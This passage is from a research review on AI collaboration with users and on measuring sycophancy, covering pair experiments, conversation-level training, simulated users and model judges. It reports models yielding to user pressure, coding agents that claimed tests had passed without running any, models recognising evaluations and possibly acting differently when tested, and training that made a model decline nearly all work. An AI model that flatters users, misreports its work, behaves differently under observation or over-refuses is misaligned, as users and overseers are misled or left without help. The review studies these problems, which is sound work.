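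Human pairs answered 95.22 per cent of 250 such questions correctly. Pairs of identical models averaged 50.48 per cent, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, reached 71.82 per cent. The models also used 438 words per conversation, compared with 200 for human pairs. People quickly settled on a few objects that both could see and worked from those, while the models often kept naming new ones. When a conversation had started to go wrong, human pairs recovered 79 per cent of the time and the best model pair 28 per cent.

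Much of this gap does not come from conversation. Sikarwar and colleagues gave some models both views at once and let them answer alone. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 78.4 per cent alone and 68.1 per cent as a pair, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.6 and 52.6. Both scored 10 to 12 points lower when they had to talk to a partner. Gemini 3 Flash pairs were about 27 points behind the human pairs, so well over half of that gap remained when one model saw both views. Reasoning before each message helped models match objects between the two views, but not judge directions or check a map of the room, on which even the best models were close to guessing.

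Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, chose a task that most models can largely solve alone, which makes the cost of collaboration easier to see. They gave 32 models small mazes drawn in text. In one condition a model saw the whole maze. In another it received two copies, each with about half the squares hidden, which together showed everything. In the third, two instances of the same model received one copy each and had to agree on every move. The difference between the second and third conditions isolates the conversation, since the information is the same. The score is

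(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go when the pair leaves the valid path or stops. A pair that gets within two steps of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Nearly every model did worse in a pair than alone. Larger models and reasoning models generally did better in pairs, so capability seems to help, though Grok 3, for example, did worse than the smaller Grok 3 Mini. The drop from working alone to working in a pair was especially large for models trained to imitate a larger one.

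Many failures came from poor grounding. Two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates without saying whether the row or the column came first, and each assumed a different order. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the second copy had no early warning of the mistake. OpenAI's o3 avoided this by opening with a full list of squares, an explicit coordinate system and a request for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini, which could also solve mazes alone, opened with a vague suggestion to share what each could see.

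| Speaks first | Speaks second | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 |

When the weaker model spoke first, o3 partly copied its loose style and planned only a step or two ahead. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models, even though o3 then left the conversation. Bringing o3 in later to help a pair of weaker models worked less well the longer they had been talking.

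### From pairs of models to people

These experiments show that joint work can fail without a confused or inexpert human. They are weaker evidence about how a model would work with a person. In the mazes, question marks showed each partner exactly which squares it was missing. Nothing marks the gaps in a patient's account, and the patient may not know that when a headache began is worth mentioning. The model has to discover what is missing, which is harder than asking for a square it knows is hidden.

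Identical models also behave similarly. In the maze experiment, pairs of identical models had 40 per cent lower odds of disagreeing than pairs of different models, so a shared misunderstanding could more easily go unchallenged. A person might catch such a mistake, as the human pairs' high recovery rate suggests, or might accept it because the model sounds confident, as two participants in the medical trial apparently did. Comparing human pairs with model pairs can't show which would happen more often when a person works with a model.

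Davidson and colleagues point out that people usually lead when they work with AI, so the effect of speaking order matters for ordinary users. A strong model that adopts a vague partner's approach to a maze might also settle for a patient's vague opening message. But developers train assistants mainly on conversations with people, so a model may respond differently to vagueness from a person than to vagueness from another model.

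## Training a model for the whole conversation

A model that answers a vague opening message straight away is often doing what its training rewarded. Ordinary preference training scores one reply at a time, and a question about what the user wants scores poorly against a finished letter or program. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go, including whether the user gets what they wanted and how much they have to read along the way.

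### Scoring a reply by what follows it

The model being trained reads a conversation so far and writes a possible reply. GPT-4o-mini then plays the user. It knows the user's goal, such as the article they hope to end up with, but its instructions tell it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes, like typing "climate chnge". The two models continue for up to two more exchanges. They do this three times from the same point, because the simulated user may react differently each time. Each continuation receives a score:

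R = success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Success measures the final answer, for example by whether a program passes its tests. Tokens are the words and word fragments that the user has to read and write, and λ sets their price. For programming tasks λ was 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens cost half a point, and the cost can't exceed one point. Engagement is a model judge's rating from 0 to 1. The reward for the original reply is the average over the continuations:

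reward = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃) / 3

Finally, training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. Wu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, but their main results come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two replies to the same message and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other.

In one of their cases, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote a complete program that also removed punctuation and common words, though the user hadn't asked for that. The simulated user objected, but the final version still failed. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences and then wrote a program that passed every test. The table uses invented numbers to show how the reward could rank the two opening replies.

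| | Complete program | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of this reply alone | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Continuation 1 | 0 − 0.50 + 0.3 = −0.20 | 1 − 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.55 |
| Continuation 2 | 1 − 0.60 + 0.3 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.30 + 0.8 = 1.50 |
| Continuation 3 | 0 − 0.55 + 0.3 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.35 + 0.8 = 0.45 |
| Average over three exchanges | 0.08 | 1.17 |

The question loses when a judge sees only the next reply but wins easily over three exchanges. The real scores in this case had the same order. But in the invented example, nearly half of the question's lead comes from the engagement rating and less than a third from better programs. A reward like this could make a model more pleasant to work with but not much more useful.

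### Results for a model from 2024

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model released in 2024. They compared the trained model with the original and with the same model given a long prompt with instructions to ask when a request lacked detail. GPT-4o-mini again simulated the user in the tests.

| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the goal article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
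| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement, documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Engagement, programs | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Engagement, maths | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The 18.5 per cent improvement in task performance reported in the abstract is the average relative gain over the prompted model in the first three rows. In maths, the trained model solved 33 of 200 problems and the prompted one solved 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Since all three tasks improved, the gain is probably real, but it is small. Engagement rose much more, as expected, because the training rewards it directly. The absolute scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far stronger.

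On the document task, a reward that combined success, cost and engagement but scored only the immediate reply did worse than versions that counted the next one to three exchanges. So looking ahead helped, and the choice of components doesn't explain the whole improvement.

The study with people was more encouraging. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 201 participants each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9 per cent rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3 per cent of those who used the untrained one. The 17.6 per cent increase in user satisfaction reported in the abstract appears to be this gap of 17.6 percentage points. With about 60 people per assistant, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 20.

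Participants also finished 10.4 per cent faster with the trained model than with the untrained one, and 15.6 per cent faster than with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. The trained model had a milder version of this problem. Some users complained that it asked for information they had already given.

To test whether the habit carries over to other work, Wu and colleagues gave ordinary questions, some of them ambiguous, to the version trained on programming. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training. GPT-4o, a much more capable model, did so for only 15 per cent. But the trained model also asked about 28 per cent of the clear questions, up from 10 per cent. If asking a needless question is as bad for the user as failing to ask a necessary one, this training helps only when more than about a third of questions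 are ambiguous.

### Rewarding a model for holding back

Later methods also reward the whole conversation, but differ in the details. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains a model to revise its reply by anticipating the user's response, and penalises it for more turns and longer messages. Li and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Maryland, developed RLAAR to address the loss of accuracy when an instruction arrives in pieces. Its reward does not depend on a judge's opinion.

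The training splits maths and programming problems into pieces and sends the model one piece per message. In nine out of ten conversations, the user eventually supplies every piece, and the model scores 1 if its last answer is correct. In the rest, the user stops early, and the model scores 1 only if its last message contains the word "Abstain". Anything else scores 0.

An untrained model would rarely earn a reward in a long conversation, so it would have little to learn from. Training therefore begins with complete problems and moves on to problems split into two pieces. The number of pieces then increases by one whenever the model's recent average reward reaches 80 per cent of what it earned on complete problems.

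The table shows average scores before and after training on four of the tasks that Laban and colleagues used.

| Model | Everything in one message | One piece per message | Holds back when information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 → 60.1 | 34.6 → 41.3 | 23.0% → 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 → 77.5 | 41.1 → 58.8 | 30.5% → 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9 → 81.4 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 33.5% → 73.4% |

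Before training, Qwen3-8B kept 63 per cent of its one-message score when the pieces of a task arrived in separate messages. Afterwards it kept 75 per cent, which cut the loss by about a third. The model also improved on two kinds of task that weren't in the training, from 46 to 63 on database queries and from 49 to 52 on tool calls. Training it to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro instead left the share at 63 per cent.

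The proportion of incomplete problems in the training data matters a lot. After training with no incomplete problems, Qwen3-1.7B held back in only 17 per cent of the cases where it should have, less often than before training. That fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess. When half of the training problems were incomplete, the model held back in 93 per cent of those cases but kept only 27 per cent of its score on solvable problems, because it had learned to decline almost everything.

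Users also need more than a model that holds back. This training teaches the model to wait, but a user can't tell from "Abstain" what information is missing, and the model hasn't learned to ask for it.

### Practice partners and real users

A model trained with a simulated user may simply learn that user's habits. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, that differed only in the simulated user. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was a model trained to imitate real users' messages from WildChat. The first two rows of the table show model judges' scores for the conversations, out of 100. The last row shows how often people preferred each trained copy to the untrained assistant.

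| Partner in the test | Untrained | Practised with role-play | Practised with imitation of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model imitating real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| 283 people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The copy trained with a role-played user gained 20 points with that simulated user and 12 with the more realistic one, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. This is strong evidence that a model can get much better at satisfying a simulated user without getting better for real ones. Training with the more realistic simulated user did improve results with real people, though the advantage of 58 to 42 is modest.

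The result casts more doubt on CollabLLM's gains in simulation than on its study with people. Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and had judges score whole conversations, whereas CollabLLM estimates the effect of each reply and rewards success at the task. But the two studies used similar writing tasks and reached different conclusions about role-played users, so CollabLLM's result needs repeating.

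Users played by a model are poor practice for an assistant because they are too easy to work with. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which 29 per cent of people's messages to a customer-service agent were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. One person, asked which order they meant, replied only "I am not sure." An assistant that has practised only with GPT-4o has little experience of getting useful information from people who answer like this.

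When Suh and colleagues used stronger models to role-play the user, the assistants they trained did not improve significantly. Among models that imitated real users, larger ones did produce better assistants. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages and varied personalities helped but did not close the gap.

Making simulated users less forthcoming isn't a simple fix either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that training with communicative users served uncommunicative ones at least as well as any schedule it tested for removing information from users' messages. *MIMESIS* (2026) replaces the role-play with a trained simulator and turns the simulator's private reactions into feedback on individual replies.

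### Collaboration in commercial models

At least one major developer, Anthropic, now trains its models for this kind of judgement. *Trustworthy agents* describes training that puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. Claude is meant to distinguish gaps it can fill through research from questions of preference that only the user can settle. Anthropic also warns that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

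Usage data are consistent with this aim. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on easier ones. But harder tasks may offer more occasions to ask, and the figures don't measure how much the training contributed.

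Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) presents a model trained from scratch to take in speech, video and text continuously and respond in real time. The company argues that "interactivity should scale alongside intelligence", which assumes that this won't happen automatically. A faster exchange could make a misunderstanding easier to correct, but the model still has to detect it.

### Better conduct without a bigger model

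RLAAR provides the clearest evidence that a model's conduct in conversation can improve without an increase in capability. Scores for complete instructions, which measure capability in the narrow sense, rose by at most 1.3 points, while scores for instructions given in pieces rose by 7 to 18 points.

Size made much less difference to that loss than training did. Qwen3-8B is almost five times as large as Qwen3-1.7B, yet before training it kept only 4 percentage points more of its one-message score. Training added about 13 points to the share that each model kept. After training, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.6 when instructions came in pieces, compared with the 53.1 that Laban and colleagues recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was far better when the instructions came all at once (94.5 against 81.4). It hadn't been trained on instructions in pieces, so the comparison shows what training can do but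 doesn't establish which model is the better collaborator.

A larger model can still be the better choice. When instructions were given in pieces, Qwen3-8B without the training scored higher than Qwen3-1.7B with it (50.6 against 41.3), because the larger model is better at the tasks.

The other two experiments are less clear on this point. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of CollabLLM's initial training conversations, so Llama may have gained some of the stronger model's skill along with new habits. Suh and colleagues found no significant change in numerical accuracy or code correctness, which suggests that problem-solving ability stayed the same. But clarity and detail were among the qualities that improved most, and both can make a reply better without changing how the model treats the user.

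To some extent, knowing when to ask is itself a capability that the training taught. A prompt alone made Llama ask more questions, but many were unnecessary, so it lacked some of the judgement as well as the habit. The model also has to make good use of the reply, and *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this step as the remaining bottleneck in answering ambiguous questions.

Knowing when to hold back may be a capability, but models with as few as 1.7 billion parameters largely acquired it by training on about 2,000 maths and programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which are far more capable, held back in only about a third of the cases where information was missing. This is unlikely to reflect a general lack of ability. More probably, their training did little to encourage waiting.

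## How far the measurements can be trusted

RLAAR's results are unusually easy to check because its maths and programming problems have known answers. Most studies of conduct lack such answers and depend on a model that judges conversations, a model that plays the user, a scripted objection, or users' opinions of their own experience. All four introduce errors. Random errors make a real link between conduct and capability harder to detect, but errors that grow or shrink as the tested model becomes more capable can create a false link or cancel out a real one.

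### Model judges

A model judge applies criteria to a transcript, so it can't detect what the user wanted beyond what they wrote. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 85 per cent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. If the experts preferred each side equally often, that correction would lower 85 per cent only to about 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

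More capable judges were far better at spotting wrong answers, but only slightly better at predicting what people prefer. On JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, which tests judges against human preferences, all 21 judges fell between 0.38 and 0.51.

Asking a judge again, or asking several judges, is only a limited check on error. Two of the judges repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while favouring answers based on their position on the page. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges ranked the systems consistently, but even the best judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with human scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded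 answers.

Model judges are especially unreliable at rating deference, which is close to what many sycophancy studies measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of the same 300 samples and found a correlation of 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Human labels aren't fully reliable either, as the annotators' disagreements over WildChat showed.

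Judges' shared blind spots are the greater danger. If the judges catch a weak model's crude errors but miss a strong model's subtle ones, behaviour will appear to improve with capability.

### Simulated users

The best evidence on simulated users comes from the Carnegie Mellon customer-service experiment, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in full in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. GPT-5.2, the customer-service agent throughout, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent of those with simulated customers.

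The simulators volunteered more information and complained less than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, except within the GPT series. In a small test, instructing GPT-5 mini to behave more like the human customers lowered its overall similarity to them from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

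Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users understated the agent's success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. A task that is hard for a weak agent may be only moderately difficult for a strong one, so simulation could understate the weak agent's success, overstate the strong one's, and create a false link with capability. A simulated user can also hide a real difference between agents if it supplies every detail unprompted, because the agents then have no chance to show whether they would have asked.

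Using a mixture of simulators may help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing tasks, but combining simulators with complementary behaviours narrowed it.

Checking the final result with a program doesn't remove the need for human judgement. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants rated as successful 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program marked as failures. They rated a third of those it passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program required the database to match one expected state exactly, which can reject a valid solution. But the participants were playing a part and had no real booking at stake, so their ratings aren't a perfect standard either.

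### The same flip rate from different behaviour

Pressure tests usually report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after the user objects. Suppose three models each answer 100 two-option questions and a user disputes every answer.

| Model | Right at first | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, checks its work | 50 | 2 | 18 | 20% | 66 |
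| Weak, switches at random | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Strong, switches at random | 90 | 18 | 2 | 20% | 74 |

The weak model that checks its work benefits from the objections, although its flip rate is the same as the others'. The two models that switch at random respond to the user in the same way, but the strong one loses 18 right answers and the weak one loses ten. Counting lost answers would suggest that more capable models yield more, but both models lose 20 per cent of the answers they had right at the start.

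Confidence complicates the comparison further. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, define a model's margin for the truth as

S = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

Yao and colleagues also measured this lead, and a right answer flips only if the user's push exceeds it. A model that gives the right answer 88 per cent of the time has a lead of 2, so a push of 2.5 flips its answer. A model at 98 per cent has a lead of about 4 and keeps its answer, even if the same push moves it just as far.

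The researchers applied this to 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Among base models, flip rates showed no clear relationship with size. But after the push, the larger model still had the higher margin in 81 per cent of comparisons, a benefit of size that the flip rates did not show. Among post-trained models, larger ones flipped less. Post-training reduced flips from 23.3 to 16.3 per cent on the same questions, mainly by increasing the models' confidence in the truth, but it helped reliably only in models above about 7 billion parameters.

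These results support the idea that greater capability reduces yielding on facts. But the test allowed only two answers and one round of pushback, and developers don't necessarily train their small and large models the same way.

### One changed sentence, a different ranking

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied the test itself. They replayed a question and a model's earlier answer, added one sentence from the user and asked for a final verdict. A control replay left out that sentence. The effect of pressure is

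Δ = flip rate with the sentence − flip rate without it

The control matters because some models change their answers without any pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26 per cent of the time on the hardest arithmetic problems.

Across 11 models and about 760,000 replays, the sentence used to express the user's disagreement largely determined which models looked sycophantic. The table shows Δ in percentage points for 240 short moral stories. In the first column, the user states the opposite verdict with fair confidence. In the second, the user says only, "I don't think your answer is right."

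| Model | Opposite opinion | Plain dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Yielding rose by 23 points on one measure and fell by 11 on the other between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Rankings based on different opinion sentences correlated at 0.82, and rankings based on different disputes correlated at 0.88. The correlation between opinion-based and dispute-based rankings was −0.01. The two kinds of sentence still gave unrelated rankings when Huang and Zhang reworded them and used 80 new stories.

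The effects were about 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers varied across repeated runs than on stories where it always gave the same answer. A model that becomes certain about more stories could therefore have a lower flip rate even if it responds to pressure in the same way when it is unsure.

The answer format also affected the results. Under pressure, models shifted towards answering "no" by as much as 26 points, whether "no" meant the action was wrong or acceptable. Including a model's written reasoning in the conversation reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only about 3 points, though it made answers more stable when nobody objected.

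On arithmetic problems, where a change of answer can be right or wrong, Sonnet 4.6 treated most objections as requests to check its work. The share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent under four of the six civil objections. When the user stated the opposite opinion, pressure made it drop wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. The same pressure made Haiku 4.5 drop right answers more often than wrong ones, by 17 points. In one reply, Haiku announced a recalculation, showed none and switched to the wrong answer.

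Two of the most capable models hardly changed their answers on the moral stories. Claude Opus 5 showed no measurable response to either sentence in the table, and GPT-6 Astra changed two of 24,000 answers. It is unclear whether this reflects sound judgement or stubbornness, because the stories have no agreed answers and neither model took part in the main arithmetic test. Nine of the 11 models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might behave differently in normal use.

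### Fixed conversations across generations

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, uses a simpler method, which is to write a situation once and give it unchanged to every model. A test costs at most a few dollars per model, so one person can repeat it with each release. Of 44 models told to pick a word, 27 answered "serendipity" at least once in four attempts.

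Another test asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. Older models agreed slightly more often when the prompt was "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when it was a neutral question, while newer models agreed less often. The effect went from +7 to −32 points across Claude generations and from +4 to −28 across GPT generations. Both names are equally good, so an unbiased model would score zero. The newest Claude was further from zero than the oldest, although Parikh describes the change as growing resistance.

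Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement above the neutral question in all 45 models, by an average of 20 points. The newer models look contrary when the question ends in "right?" and sycophantic when it ends in "maybe?". "Maybe?" also weakens the claim, so some of the extra agreement may be reasonable.

In four-turn scenes, the user pressed the model, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in 43 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those released since mid-2025. How the models resisted depended on their developer. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered alternatives. Google's cited their own rules or nature three times as often as the average model, while OpenAI's rarely did and gave fewer warnings. Model judges labelled these habits and agreed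 well with a human coder on nearly all of them (kappas of 0.80 to 0.87), which suggests that judges are more reliable when the question is narrow.

Parikh also compared what 14 combinations of coding agent and harness did with what they told the user. Each combination replied six times to a user who insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction all six times, and Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so six times in one harness and three times in another. In a separate check of final messages against command logs, Claude Code had a reporting fault in two of 18 runs and Gemini CLI in five, while most combinations had none. These faults included claiming that tests had passed without running any. The samples are very small. A combination with no failures in six replies could still have a true failure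 rate of about 40 per cent.

The drop from 43 to 23 per cent is encouraging, but like Queen and Zou's trend lines, it is measured against release dates, not capability. Parikh also recommends adding new scenes, in case models have trained on the public ones.

### What experts mean by sycophancy

Researchers don't agree on which behaviours a sycophancy score should include. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts.

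 Of the papers, 44 covered open agreement with a checkable false claim, but only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities or status.

Almost all the experts (94.3 per cent) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. They rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, so less than a fifth of the variation reflected shared views about the behaviours. The average across all 106 experts was very reliable (0.96), but only because individual differences cancel out in such a large group. The average rating was 1.74 for unwarranted praise and 0.21, close to neutral, for deferential language.

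This disagreement affects published rankings. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on the SycEval benchmark, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how models validate people seeking advice. A combined score could rise or fall with capability depending on how it weights the two behaviours.

Most of the experts (88.7 per cent) also named preference training as the main cause of sycophancy. The experiments that followed models through each stage of training only partly support that view.

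### Users' own ratings

Users know what they wanted, which no judge can tell from a transcript. But they can't mark down a failure they haven't noticed, such as a deleted spreadsheet. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also rated approving replies more highly than critical ones.

Some sycophancy is also pleasant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links one component of it, excitement, with positive impressions of the model, but finds no such link for another, obsequiousness. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's ratings reflected what they expected of a model more than how it performed. Users who know they have the newest model may rate it higher just for that, which would create a false link between capability and ratings. Flattery could hide a real link by raising a weaker model's ratings.

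### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

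Models that can recognise a test when asked don't necessarily think about it unprompted. In experiments on users' preferences, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5 per cent of their written reasoning, though a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

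If stronger models recognise more tests and behave better in them, behaviour will seem to improve with capability even if it stays the same in real use. The opposite bias is also possible, since a model may take more risks when it recognises that a scenario isn't real. A 25-turn argument about traffic lights is probably easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary WildChat request.

### A study that could isolate capability

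A decisive study would train models of at least four sizes on the same data with the same rewards, then repeat this with a second training recipe. One recipe could reward each reply separately, and the other could reward the whole conversation, including necessary questions and candid reports. Each recipe has to stay fixed across sizes because Huang and Cai found that post-training can raise or lower how much models yield on average. Researchers would also keep their own copies of the models, since a developer can change the model behind a name, as OpenAI apparently did with ChatGPT-5.

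Each model would first do a set of fully specified tasks alone, to measure its capability. Real users would then bring their own work and privately write down what they want and what the model must not change. Each user would spend several turns on the work with a randomly assigned model, without knowing which one. The model has less reason to suspect a test when the work is real, and researchers could use the user's note to check whether the model understood them.

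One group of raters would compare the result with the note without reading the conversation. Another would score conduct from the conversation and the command log without knowing whether the result was good. They would keep separate counts of necessary and needless questions, and of valid and mistaken objections. They would report lapses per step and per task, and would give raw rates because a pass mark like RealCLI's can exaggerate small differences. Model judges could help with any label on which they match human raters for both weak and strong models. A week later, the users would report any problems they had found since.

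| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Conduct improves with size under both recipes | The lapses came mainly from missing skill |
| Conduct depends on the recipe but not on size | The lapses came mainly from training |
| Conduct improves with size under one recipe and worsens under the other | More capable models learn more thoroughly whatever the reward favours |

A study would need about 290 users per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent between two models. A study of eight models would need about 2,300 users, slightly fewer than took part in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Training the models would be harder than recruiting the users. Academic groups could train small models, but only a large developer could extend the study to frontier models.
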